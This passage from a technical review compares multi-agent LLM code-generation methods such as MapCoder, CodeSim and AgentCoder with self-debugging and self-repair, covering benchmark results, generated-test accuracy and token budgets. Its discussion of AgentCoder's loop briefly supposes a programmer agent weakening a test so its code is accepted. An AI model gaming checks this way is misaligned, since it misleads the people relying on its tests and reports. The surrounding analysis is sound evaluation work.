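Islam and colleagues tested this more directly with CodeSim. They asked ChatGPT twice for five extra tests per HumanEval problem and kept only the tests that appeared in both replies. CodeSim's score fell from 86% to 78%. When they instead added five correct tests from HumanEval-ET, it rose to 89%. Extra tests do help when they are correct, but keeping only the tests that appeared in both replies did not filter out enough of the wrong ones. The experiment used only ChatGPT, so a model that writes better tests might still gain from the tests it generates.

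### Similar plans and unreliable scores

MapCoder prompts the model for distinct example problems, but Zhu and colleagues found that the problems it invents are often nearly the same, and so are the plans. They give an example but don't report how often this happens. MapCoder's design makes such repetition likely because the model writes all the problems in a single reply, and every planning call includes the same tutorial on the same algorithm.

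A wrong choice of algorithm in that first call can therefore affect every plan. Islam and colleagues inspected five xCodeEval problems that call for dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it in a table. MapCoder sometimes misread the problem and sometimes tried a greedy or brute-force method. When it did choose dynamic programming, it had trouble building the table.

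*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) suggests that varied plans help. Its method, PlanSearch, has the model make many different observations about a problem and builds plans from them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, at least one of 200 programs was correct for 77.0% of the problems (pass@200), compared with 60.6% when the programs were drawn without plans. Across the paper's models and benchmarks, methods that produced more varied ideas tended to gain more from searching. MapCoder would probably gain less from the same variety, because it submits only one program and has only a few visible examples to help choose it.

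A different problem with the confidence score is that the same model writes and grades the plan. Zhu and colleagues note that choosing the best plan therefore depends heavily on the model's ability. A model that mistakes a subsequence check for a solution to "Backspace" is unlikely to give that plan a low score.

A bad ranking often does limited harm, though. If the program from the top plan fails the visible tests, MapCoder tries the next plan, which takes a few extra calls. The harm is greater when a wrong plan produces a program that happens to pass, because MapCoder then submits it without trying the others. Islam and colleagues' ablations don't test taking the plans in random order, so they don't show how much the scores help. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* lists a later approach that looks for consensus across several plans, so the model doesn't have to grade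 each plan in isolation.

Planning can also make a pipeline fail on problems that a simpler method solves. Zhu and colleagues compared MapCoder with three pipelines that don't use its multiple plans. On HumanEval, MapCoder solved 97 problems and the others solved 77, including 21 that MapCoder missed. Some of those 21 are probably due to chance, since two runs of the same system would also solve slightly different sets of problems. Zhu and colleagues' own pipeline, AdaCoder, first writes a program without a plan. It plans only if that program fails, and it includes the error in the planning prompt so that a new error leads to a new plan.

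### CodeSim: checking the plan before writing the code

MapCoder tests a plan only by turning it into a program. CodeSim, by Islam and colleagues, also checks the plan before writing any code. Its planning agent invents one example problem and writes one plan. A second model call works through the plan on a visible example and compares the result with the expected output. If they differ, a third call revises the plan. The coding agent then writes the program, and a script runs it on the visible tests, as in MapCoder. If the program fails, the debugging agent traces it step by step on a failing input before changing anything. After d failed repairs, CodeSim starts again with a new plan, up to p times.

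Both simulations are predictions by the model, like the simulated tester in Self-Collaboration. In the paper's worked example, a HumanEval function must return the even digits between two numbers. For 2 and 8 the answer is [2, 4, 6, 8], and for 10 and 14 it is an empty list, because no single digit is that large. The model planned to collect all the even numbers in the range, and approved the plan after getting the right answer for 2 and 8. The program then failed on 10 and 14. In the debugging step, the model traced the code to [10, 12, 14], concluded that the plan was correct and the code was at fault, and switched to checking individual digits. The plan itself was wrong, and simulating it on 10 and 14 would have shown this.

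CodeSim makes one plan at a time, so it needs fewer calls on easy problems. It can finish in three calls, and on HumanEval it averaged 7 with ChatGPT and 5 with GPT-4, against MapCoder's 17 and 15. Its worst case is slightly higher than MapCoder's, at 45 calls for p = d = 5, since each plan can take four calls and five repairs. With GPT-4 on CodeContests, it used more tokens than MapCoder, about 41,700 against 38,700. CodeSim's planning call receives only the problem, so nothing makes a new plan differ from a failed one.

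With GPT-4o on HumanEval, CodeSim scored 92.1% without either simulation, 93.3% with one and 95.1% with both. The full version solved five more tasks than the simplest one. The gain over MapCoder was larger with the weaker model, ChatGPT, with which CodeSim scored 86.0% on HumanEval and 16.4% on CodeContests, against MapCoder's 80.5% and 12.7%. With GPT-4, CodeSim solved one more HumanEval task and one more CodeContests problem than MapCoder, and the two systems tied on APPS.

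## Giving test writing to a separate agent: how AgentCoder works

Unlike MapCoder, AgentCoder relies on generated tests. Huang and colleagues argue that the two or three tests in a typical prompt miss too many bugs, and that a model can write reliable tests if it writes them in a separate call, without seeing the program.

### Two model roles and a script

The programmer receives the function's first line and docstring, then follows a chain-of-thought prompt to reason through the problem before writing the function. The test designer receives the same text but not the programmer's code. Its prompt calls for basic cases, edge cases such as an empty list, and large inputs to check speed. Each test is a Python assertion, a line that calls the function on a fixed input and raises an error if the result differs from the expected output.

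The test executor is a script that makes no model calls. It extracts the code and the tests from the two replies, joins them and runs them with a five-second time limit. If every test passes, AgentCoder returns the program. Otherwise the script sends the error message to the programmer, which writes a new version. The loop stops after five rounds.

An easy task therefore takes two model calls and the hardest takes seven, compared with 12 to 41 for MapCoder on HumanEval. Huang and colleagues describe a loop in which the tests never change, so the programmer can't weaken a test to get its code accepted, but a wrong test also stays in place for all five rounds.

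### One failed round and its repair

The paper's running example is `has_close_elements`, a HumanEval task. The function must return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. One visible example is [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] with a threshold of 0.5, where the answer is False.

Huang and colleagues show a faulty program that CodeCoT produced for this task. CodeCoT is an earlier method in which one agent writes both the code and the tests. The program subtracts each later number from each earlier one and returns True if any difference is at most the threshold. Because it doesn't take the absolute value, it returns True for any list in ascending order, where these differences are negative.

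Suppose AgentCoder's programmer had written this draft. The test designer's reply, as printed in the paper, contains eight tests. The draft passes the first, [1.0, 2.5, 3.5, 5.0] with a threshold of 1.0 and an expected answer of True, because 1.0 − 2.5 is negative. It fails the second, [1.0, 3.0, 5.0, 7.0] with a threshold of 1.5, because it computes 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0 and returns True when the expected answer is False. The script sends back the error, and the programmer wraps the subtraction in `abs()`. The smallest distance is now 2.0, so the function returns False and passes the test. The corrected program matches the one the paper prints as AgentCoder's.

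Two of the printed tests are wrong. The task's wording is "closer than", so two numbers exactly 1.0 apart should not count when the threshold is 1.0. The expected answer in the first test is True, but the closest numbers in its list are 2.5 and 3.5. In another test, the expected answer is True for three copies of 3.0 with a threshold of 0.0. A correct program would fail both tests, but AgentCoder's program passes them because it checks for "less than or equal to". The programmer and the test designer misread the task in the same way, although neither saw the other's work.

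The corrected program would also fail one of the large tests. That test uses 100,000 numbers and the answer is False, so the program must compare about five billion pairs, which Python can't do in five seconds. None of the eight tests covers a list where the larger number comes first, although the paper says that AgentCoder's tests do. A program that subtracted the earlier number from the later one, again without `abs()`, would pass all six small tests but give the wrong answer for [2.0, 1.0] with a threshold of 0.5.

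### Why the test designer doesn't see the code

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for having separate agents write the code and the tests. A model that writes tests right after its own code may carry over the code's assumptions. For example, if the code doesn't handle empty lists, the tests may not check for them either. A model that does both jobs in one conversation may also do each of them worse.

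AgentCoder presents `has_close_elements` as a case of the first problem, but it is a poor one. CodeCoT's first printed test is the visible example [1.0, 2.0, 3.0], and CodeCoT's faulty program fails it.

A later experiment in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) gives better evidence. Huang, Zhang and colleagues asked 11 models to write tests from different prompts, using only tasks that at least one model had got wrong. They counted a test as accurate if the reference solution passed it. The table gives the average share of accurate tests.

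| Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 78.3% | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Description and correct code | 80.4% | 75.4% | 66.0% |
| Description and incorrect code | 57.1% | 46.3% | 37.9% |

Showing the model incorrect code lowers accuracy by 21 to 29 points compared with showing it no code, while correct code raises it by at most 3.5 points. A pipeline therefore loses little by hiding code from the test writer when the code hasn't yet been verified.

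The models copied mistakes from the code. When the prompt contained only an incorrect HumanEval program, 41.5% of the tests they wrote passed on that program, compared with 30.7% of the tests they wrote from a correct program.

The effect is smaller when a model tests its own program, a situation AgentCoder's design avoids. The gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect code averaged 8.5 points for the model's own code and 17.1 points for code from elsewhere.

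### What each agent adds

Huang and colleagues tested reduced versions of AgentCoder with GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Version | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 61.0% | 52.4% | 47.9% | 35.0% |
| Programmer and test designer | 64.0% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| Programmer and test executor | 64.6% | 55.5% | 69.3% | 51.4% |
| One agent writing code and tests | 71.3% | 61.6% | 79.4% | 59.1% |
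| All three | 79.9% | 77.4% | 89.9% | 89.1% |

Without the executor, the programmer reads the generated tests and judges whether its code would pass them. Without the designer, the executor script runs only the visible tests. The programmer solves five or six more HumanEval tasks with either addition than it does alone, and 31 more with both. Generated tests seem to be of little use unless something runs them, and the script has little to run when there are only two or three visible tests.

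The MBPP scores suggest the two versions differed in more than their tests. The usual MBPP prompt already includes the scoring tests, so no generated test could give better feedback. Yet the score was 69.3% with the prompt's tests and 89.9% with generated tests. The version without a test designer may have had fewer rounds of repair. If so, part of the gain the paper credits to the designer's tests comes from extra attempts.

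Most of the improvement on HumanEval comes in the first round, which raises the score by 13.4 points, from the programmer's 61.0% to 74.4%. The next four rounds bring it to 75.6%, 76.2%, 78.7% and 79.9%, a combined gain of 5.5 points, or nine tasks.

### One agent doing both jobs

The merged version, in which one agent writes the code and then the tests in the same conversation, solves 14 fewer HumanEval tasks than the full pipeline. Its tests are also less accurate, at 61.0% on HumanEval against 87.8% for the separate test designer, and 51.8% against 89.9% on MBPP. Their line coverage, the share of the reference solution's lines that they run, is lower too, at 72.5% against 87.5% on HumanEval and 75.9% against 89.5% on MBPP.

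Huang and colleagues conclude that writing code and writing tests need separate agents. But their comparison changes more than the number of agents. The separate test designer has a detailed prompt that asks for basic, edge and large cases, and the merged agent's prompt, which the paper doesn't print, may have been less careful.

Prompting matters a good deal when a single agent writes both the code and the tests. The paper reports three such setups with GPT-3.5-turbo, and the accuracy of their tests on HumanEval is 47.0% for the plain model, 61.0% for the merged agent and 67.1% for CodeCoT. CodeCoT's code scored 79.3% on HumanEval, one task behind AgentCoder, and 89.5% on MBPP, so a single agent can do much better than the merged version on the original benchmarks. AgentCoder's lead over CodeCoT is much larger on the versions with more tests, at 77.4% to 69.5% on HumanEval-ET and 89.1% to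 63.0% on MBPP-ET.

The 2024 experiment allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost because the agent sees its own code. GPT-3.5-turbo's tests were 80.0% accurate from the description alone, 82.4% with correct code and 62.0% with incorrect code. If 61% of the programmer's drafts are correct, the expected accuracy with the code in view is

$$0.61 \times 82.4 + 0.39 \times 62.0 \approx 74.4$$

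This is about 6 points below the accuracy without code, while the merged agent lost 27 points. The estimate is crude, since the 2024 tasks were harder and the incorrect code mostly came from other models. It still suggests that much of the merged agent's loss has another cause, such as a weaker prompt or the difficulty of doing two jobs in one reply. A cleaner experiment would run the test designer's prompt with and without the code and keep the rest of the loop the same.

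### What a wrong test does to a correct program

The separate test designer still makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues report that 87.8% of its HumanEval tests are accurate with GPT-3.5-turbo and 89.6% with GPT-4. In the 2024 experiment, when GPT-4 wrote HumanEval tests from the description alone, 99.3% of the wrong tests had a valid input but a wrong expected output. The test writer has to work out the expected output without running any code.

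Suppose that one task in ten gets a test that the reference solution fails. Out of 100 tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo's first draft is correct on about 61, and about six of those correct drafts get a wrong test. The script reports an error each time, and the programmer agent can find out that the test is at fault only by rereading the task. If the agent changes the function to satisfy the test, the program becomes wrong but passes, and AgentCoder submits it. If the agent keeps the function's behaviour, the test fails in every round, and AgentCoder submits the correct program only because the rounds run out.

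About four of the 39 wrong drafts are also checked against a wrong test. A correct fix would still fail that test, so the loop would make the programmer agent keep changing code that is already right.

Whether the loop pays off depends on how many drafts are correct to begin with. Let p be the share of correct first drafts, w the share of tasks with a wrong test, b the chance that repair breaks a correct program that meets one, and r the share of wrong drafts that the loop repairs. Then

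$$\text{change in score} = r(1 - p) - p\,w\,b$$

With p = 0.61 and w = 0.1, wrong tests can lower the score by at most 6.1 points, while repairing wrong drafts can raise it by up to 39. With p = 0.92 and the same w, the maximum loss is 9.2 points and the maximum gain is 8, so the pipeline could lower the score even if it repaired every wrong draft.

The assumption of one task in ten may be too optimistic. The AgentCoder paper doesn't specify whether its accuracy figures count single tests or whole sets of tests, and the two can differ widely. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote ten tests for each HumanEval task. It got 89.8% of the expected outputs right, but only 59.2% of the sets had no mistakes. Asking for 20 tests lowered the share of sets without mistakes to 48.2%, probably because the extra tests included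 harder edge cases.

Chen and colleagues then ran GPT-4o's programs on tests it had written itself and showed it the failures. Its first drafts scored 92.1%, and its score was 89.0% after one round of repair and 91.5% after two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell further, from 94.5% to 87.2%, and Llama-3-70B fell from 79.9% to 73.8%. When GPT-4o got feedback from the benchmark's own tests instead, its score rose to 95.1% after two rounds. On HumanEval and MBPP, a program that failed a generated test was more often correct than wrong.

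In one of these cases, GPT-4o had correctly written `can_arrange`, which returns the last index in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it. In a list of five falling numbers, for example, the first drop is at index 1 and the last is at index 4. The generated test gave 1 as the expected output, but the correct answer was 4. GPT-4o assumed the test was right, reinterpreted the task and broke the function.

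GPT-4o usually kept its correct programs when a test was wrong, though. If the mistakes were spread evenly across tasks, about 38 of its 92 correct programs per 100 tasks would have faced a wrong test, but its score fell by only 3 points in the first round. That puts b at around one in ten. AgentCoder sends the error message, but telling the model only that its program had failed, without showing it the failing test, did less damage. GPT-4o then scored 91.5% after one round and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93.9%.

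On LiveCodeBench, where GPT-4o's first drafts solved only 46.0% of the problems, the same bare report of failure raised the score to 49.3%. Most programs that failed a test there were wrong, as expected from the formula.

A low value of b would also help explain why Islam and colleagues traced only 8% of Reflexion's HumanEval failures and 15% of its MBPP failures to wrong tests. They don't say clearly which base model these shares refer to. Based on Reflexion's scores with GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the shares amount to one to four HumanEval tasks and 13 to 16 of the 397 MBPP problems. The MBPP losses come to 3 or 4 points, more than the 2.8 points by which Reflexion trailed direct prompting with GPT-4, so even these few failures were enough to cancel the benefit of the loop on MBPP.

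Generated tests can also let a wrong program through, as they did with "closer than". The review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment on 449 tasks in real code repositories. Among the first patches to pass the generated tests, 50 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 229 and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 failed the hidden evaluation. AgentCoder's loop stops at the first pass, so it never returns to such programs.

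### Separation with weak and strong test writers

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a separate test writer helps when the quality of its tests varies. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from real Python projects. As in AgentCoder, one agent writes a test without seeing the repair, and another revises the code but cannot change the test. A script accepts the test only if the buggy code fails it.

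The repair agent, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, fixed 61.2% of the bugs without any generated tests. It fixed 57.3% with tests from the same Qwen model and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model. The Qwen model wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference repair for only 22.2% of the bugs, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6-sol. After Tao and colleagues trained the Qwen test writer, it wrote such a test for 62.2% of the bugs, and the untrained repair agent fixed 64.1%.

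The two jobs were separate in all of these runs, so separation alone did not make the feedback useful. Tao and colleagues point out that separate contexts don't make the agents' errors independent, since both agents can misread the same bug report.

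## Repairing a program from feedback: what self-debugging adds over trying again

MapCoder and AgentCoder both get much of their gain from repair. But a repair is also another attempt, and a model that discarded the program and started again would sometimes succeed too. Comparing a repair loop with a single draft therefore measures the effects of feedback and of an extra attempt together. To separate them, researchers have to compare repair with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

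### Self-Debugging and its forms of feedback

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the general form of the loop. The model writes a program, an interpreter runs it, and the model explains the program, then revises it using the result and the explanation. The loop stops when the program passes the tests or, if there are no tests, when the model judges it correct. Otherwise it stops after ten rounds. The prompt includes a few worked examples of debugging.

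Chen and colleagues compare four kinds of feedback. Simple feedback is one sentence stating that the program is wrong and asking for a fix. Unit-test feedback adds the failed tests and what the program returned. With code explanation, the model also describes its program line by line in English, which programmers call rubber duck debugging. With trace feedback, the model works through the program on a sample input and writes down the intermediate values, which it predicts rather than gets from the interpreter.

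Explaining its code can help a model repair it even without tests. In the paper's worked example, the model must write a database query listing the customers who have both "On Road" and "Shipped" orders. The first query joins the two conditions with OR. The model explains that this returns customers with either status, compares that with the question and rejects the query. The second query uses AND, which looks for a single order with both statuses and returns an empty table. The third finds the customers for each status separately and keeps those in both groups.

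The table gives the score before debugging and the best score among the kinds of feedback tested. Spider is a set of database questions, and TransCoder asks for Python translations of C++ functions.

| Dataset | Tests in the prompt | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | none | 81.3 → 84.1% | 71.1 → 72.2% | 73.2 → 73.6% | 64.7 → 64.9% |
| TransCoder | all 10 | 80.4 → 92.5% | 89.1 → 92.7% | 77.3 → 90.4% | 70.0 → 76.6% |
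| MBPP | 1 of 3 | 61.4 → 70.8% | 67.6 → 74.2% | 72.8 → 80.6% | 47.2 → 53.2% |

Self-debugging gains little without tests. When tests are available, most of the gain on MBPP comes from simple feedback, the least informative message. It raised GPT-4 from 72.8% to 78.8%, and test results and explanations added less than 2 points. Simple feedback still needs a test run to identify the failing programs, so its gain could come mostly from giving the model another try. On the translation task, however, simple feedback raised GPT-4 by only 3.6 points and test results added another 7.9, perhaps because the output shows differences between C++ and Python that are hard to see in the code.

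Chen and colleagues also argue that debugging reduces the number of programs a model needs to sample. On Spider, Codex was as accurate when it debugged one program as when it chose among 16 without debugging, and debugging from 8 programs beat choosing among 32. This comparison counts only the starting programs and leaves out the tokens used for explanations and revisions.

### Reflexion's notes and LDB's variable values

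*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a written diagnosis to the loop. After a failure, a separate call asks the model what went wrong, and the answer goes into a memory that the next attempt can read. For programming tasks, this memory holds only one note, and the next prompt contains the last program, the test results and the note. The model writes the tests itself, at most six per task.

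To find out whether the notes matter, Shinn and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval tasks, translated into the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With tests but no notes it also solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. With notes but no tests it solved only 52%, because it kept editing programs that were already correct when no tests showed that they were. They conclude that debugging by blind trial and error fails on hard tasks. The evidence is thin, since the 8-point gain from adding notes to tests is only four tasks. On the original Python HumanEval, a weaker open model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% both with and without Reflexion.

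Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Self-Debugging, point out in a 2025 study of generated tests that Reflexion evaluates programs on the hidden tests before it repairs them. Reflexion's 91% on HumanEval is therefore not a clean measure of what a model can do with its own tests, a problem that Islam and colleagues don't mention in their comparison.

LDB, the Large Language Model Debugger, gives the model a record of what happened inside a program so that it doesn't have to guess. Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024), in *Debug like a Human*, run the program on a visible test it has failed and split the run into basic blocks, which are stretches of code with no branches. A script records the values of the variables after each block. The model receives the whole sequence in one prompt, judges whether each block is correct, explains why, and writes a new program. If the run is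 long, the prompt includes only the first five and last five blocks.

One example is `is_sorted`, a HumanEval function that must return True for a list in ascending order, but False if any number appears more than twice. The draft returned False as soon as a number appeared twice, so it failed on [1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4]. The model approved the five blocks that initialise the list and compare neighbouring numbers. It marked the last block wrong because the condition was `count > 1`, and changed this to `count > 2`.

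With GPT-3.5, LDB raised HumanEval from 73.8% to 82.9%, TransCoder from 82.3% to 87.7% and MBPP from 67.6% to 76.0%. The best version of Self-Debugging reached 81.1%, 86.1% and 74.4% on the same benchmarks. LDB was ahead on all three, but by small margins, equal to three tasks on HumanEval. With StarCoder, LDB solved one more HumanEval task than the first drafts.

Zhong and colleagues also plotted repeated sampling, in which GPT-3.5 writes new programs until one passes the visible tests. After about three rounds, Self-Debugging and repeated sampling followed much the same curve, and both had nearly stopped improving. LDB kept improving slowly, from 82.9% to 84.1% over ten more rounds, a gain of two tasks. The comparison is by round, and a round of LDB is far longer than one new program.

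### Counting the tokens

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, treat repair as a tree with the task at its root. The model writes several first drafts, and for each failed draft it writes one or more replies, each containing an explanation of the error and a revised program. Ten drafts with one repair each make 20 programs, so the fair comparison is with pass@20 from the same model without repair.

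Counting programs still leaves the explanations free. Olausson and colleagues therefore also define pass@t, the pass rate at a given number of tokens:

$$\text{pass@}t = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{the tree contains a passing program}\right] \quad \text{at} \quad t = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{tokens written in the tree}\right]$$

Both averages are over tasks and repeated trees. Each setting gives one point on a graph of pass rate against average tokens. Fresh attempts give a curve on the same graph, and repair is worth the tokens it uses only if its point lies above that curve.

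The following numbers are invented. Suppose a program takes 200 tokens and an explanation takes 100. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a fresh draft passes 60% of the time on the easy ones and 10% of the time on the hard ones. One repair fixes 30% of all failed drafts. The model stops as soon as a program passes.

| Strategy (invented numbers) | Average tokens | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
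| One draft | 200 | 35.0% |
| Up to two fresh drafts | 330 | 51.5% |
| Up to three fresh drafts | 427 | 60.4% |
| One draft, then one explained repair | 395 | 54.5% |

The repair strategy writes at most two programs per task and solves 3 percentage points more tasks than two fresh drafts. But it uses 395 tokens per task on average, because 65% of tasks need a 300-token repair. Interpolating between the results for two and three fresh drafts gives a solve rate of about 57.4% at 395 tokens, which is about 3 points higher than repair achieves. To match fresh drafts at equal token use, repair would have to fix about 34.5% of failed drafts.

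Even pass@t slightly favours repair, because it counts only the tokens the model writes. A repair prompt also contains the failed program and the error message, which the user pays for as input.

### Results on HumanEval and APPS

Olausson and colleagues tested Code Llama 13B Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 APPS problems. On APPS, GPT-4 with repair beat generating the same number of programs from scratch by up to 8% in relative terms. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only at the largest budgets, while Code Llama mostly matched or fell behind its from-scratch baseline. On HumanEval, Code Llama's best gain was 10% and GPT-3.5's was 3%, since GPT-3.5 already solved nearly everything with enough attempts. At small budgets, the gains were close to zero for every model.

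The split between initial drafts and repairs matters more than the total number of programs generated. On APPS, GPT-4 with 10 drafts and one repair each did 1.05 times as well as fresh sampling, but with two drafts and 10 repairs each it did 0.97 times as well. More drafts make it more likely that at least one is close to a correct program. In AdaCoder's tests of MapCoder on small models, extra plans also helped, while extra repairs mostly didn't.

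The token-based comparison gave broadly the same result. Repair looked somewhat worse when the model tried to fix each draft before starting the next, especially where first drafts often passed. With the GPT models, repair helped more on harder problems. GPT-3.5's relative gain reached 34% on competition-level APPS problems, though from a very low base. Code Llama benefited less as problems got harder, so difficulty alone doesn't predict when repair will help. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a model's chance of fixing a program and its chance of writing a correct one from scratch rise together, so either approach can work better.

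They gave both strategies the full test suite, so they could always identify a correct program. In a pipeline with only two or three visible tests, a wrong program can pass, and each extra program, fresh or repaired, adds another chance of that.

### Better diagnoses make better repairs

Olausson and colleagues suspected that repair gains so little because the models could fix errors but not find them. To test this, they had a stronger model write the explanation while the weaker model still wrote the code. The table gives the share of repaired programs that passed all the tests.

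| Writes the code | Explains the error | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | Code Llama | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Code Llama | GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 2.2% |
| Code Llama | GPT-4 | 39.3% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 22.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | not reported | 11.5% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 49.6% | 10.8% |

With GPT-4's explanations, Code Llama's success rate on HumanEval more than quadrupled. GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's explanations fixed slightly more of its failed APPS programs than GPT-4 fixed of its own, but GPT-4's failures were harder cases because it had already solved many of the easier ones. Repair with stronger explanations beat both fresh sampling and ordinary self-repair. But that comparison prices GPT-4 and Code Llama tokens equally, and a user who can call GPT-4 could also ask it to write the program.

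Fifteen graduate students and one professional engineer then explained the errors in 40 failed GPT-4 programs, with two people assigned to each program. GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. GPT-4's own explanations led to a correct program 33.3% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the human ones. On the competition problems the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%, though these came from only three tasks.

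Olausson and colleagues read all the explanations to see what made the difference. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human participants. The participants more often suggested a change of approach, and they sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. The participants had an advantage, because the survey showed them two of GPT-4's explanations along with the program. Still, GPT-4's confidence in wrong diagnoses seems to be a large part of what limited its repairs.

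### A verdict from a bad test, or a trace without a verdict

Olausson and colleagues gave their models correct tests. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that had only tests they wrote themselves, and distinguished two kinds of feedback. Post-execution feedback comes after the program finishes and is either a bare statement that it failed or the details of the failure, with the expected and actual outputs. In-execution feedback is an LDB-style trace of variable values after each block, with no expected output or pass/fail result, so models had to judge each block from the task description and the values alone.

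Their LiveCodeBench results, split by difficulty, show why the first kind hurts on easy problems. The table compares first drafts with the programs after two rounds of each kind of feedback.

| Model | Easy: first draft | Easy: failure details | Easy: trace | Medium: first draft | Medium: failure details | Medium: trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.8% | 33.1% | 38.3% | 34.9% |
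| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.1% | 85.5% | 93.7% | 48.0% | 43.3% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.3% | 63.5% | 71.1% | 10.3% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 74.8% | 66.7% | 76.1% | 23.4% | 21.1% | 24.0% |

On easy problems most first drafts are correct, so a failed test is often a bad test. On medium problems most drafts are wrong, so a failed test more often means the code is wrong. GPT-4o gained 5 points on medium problems, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much, even though about half its drafts were wrong. The share of wrong drafts therefore doesn't fully explain the results, which also depend on whether the model can recognise a bad test.

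The trace avoids this problem because it needs only a test's input, not the expected output, which models usually get wrong. One round of trace feedback raised GPT-4o's score on HumanEval from 92.1% to 93.3%, whereas failure details had lowered it by 3 points. On the MBPP set with extra tests, two rounds of traces raised its score from 76.5% to 79.1%.

Zhong and colleagues left open whether a model could correct itself from a trace without knowing whether the result was right. It seems that it can, though most of the gains are only a point or two. On LiveCodeBench as a whole, traces raised GPT-4o's score by 1.6 points, about half of what it gained when told only that its program had failed. The main advantage of traces is that they rarely make results worse, although Llama-3-70B lost 1.6 points on the extended MBPP set.

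### Matched budgets on newer models

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) uses a placebo control, as in medical trials. When a program failed, the model got up to eight more tries under one of four conditions. The experiment used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, all released in 2024, on the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with extra tests. The numbers in brackets are output tokens.

| What the model receives after a failure | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
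|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9% (63k) | 77.8% (76k) | 82.0% (49k) |
| Its failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% (90k) | 70.9% (89k) | 80.2% (59k) |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% (129k) | 73.5% (84k) | 81.0% (55k) |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose first | 68.8% (345k) | 74.3% (284k) | 82.8% (122k) |

The first drafts scored 56.6%, 59.8% and 70.9%. Repair from test output raised the smallest model's score 12.2 points above its first draft, but the result was 6.1 points lower than starting again. Test output gave no detectable improvement over the bare notice at any model size, even though the failing inputs came from the tests used for scoring, which should have favoured feedback. At 7B, the differences between the conditions are too small to distinguish from chance.

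Verma attributes the penalty for showing a model its failed program to anchoring, the tendency to write the same program again. Between 33% and 68% of the retries that showed the old program were nearly identical to it, against 2% to 14% of the blind ones. Prompt length does not explain the penalty, since adding solutions to other tasks made no measurable difference. DeepSeek-Coder models showed the same penalty, at 13.8 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter version and 4.5 points for the 6.7-billion one. Across six configurations, the penalty shrank as the first drafts improved. That fits the explanation, because a better model's failed draft is a better place to start, but six configurations are too few to establish a general rule.

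*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that repeated revision raises test scores mainly because models change more of the code, while the precision of their edits stays the same or falls. Adding unit tests and error messages often made the edits even less precise. A repair that rewrites most of a program is close to a fresh attempt with a longer prompt.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested larger models and got results more favorable to repair. It compared up to four repairs of a first draft with five independent programs on HumanEval.

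| Model | Repair | Tokens | Fresh attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195k | 79.9% | 219k |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155k | 86.0% | 255k |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102k | 92.7% | 223k |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112k | 90.9% | 231k |

Arimbur concludes that repair becomes more competitive as models improve and is always more token-efficient, but the second claim doesn't hold up well. The repair loop stopped at the first success, while the token counts for fresh attempts are consistent with five programs for every problem, even those the first program solved. If Llama 3.3 70B had also stopped making fresh attempts after its first success on each problem, and its first sample had passed as often as its first draft did in the repair runs, it would have needed about 240 to 280 programs instead of 820, or roughly 67,000 to 78,000 tokens. Repair used 112,000, and the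 difference would be enough for at least eight more attempts at each of the 15 problems the model never solved.

The second claim is more plausible. Llama 3.3 70B solved four more tasks with repair than with fresh attempts, and Scout solved six more. The two methods used different sampling temperatures, which control how varied a model's outputs are, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference. But the trend agrees with Verma's, where fresh attempts do better than repair with the weakest models, and the advantage disappears or reverses as the models get better. Arimbur left both Gemini models out of the comparison to save money, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest score after repair in the study (96.3%).

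Models also repair some kinds of error more often than others. In Arimbur's runs on HumanEval, they eventually fixed about 77% of failures caused by an undefined name and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of programs that ran but returned a wrong answer. The error message for an undefined name nearly contains the fix, while a wrong answer shows only that the logic is faulty somewhere. Wrong answers were also the most common kind of failure for every model.

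### How quickly the rounds stop paying

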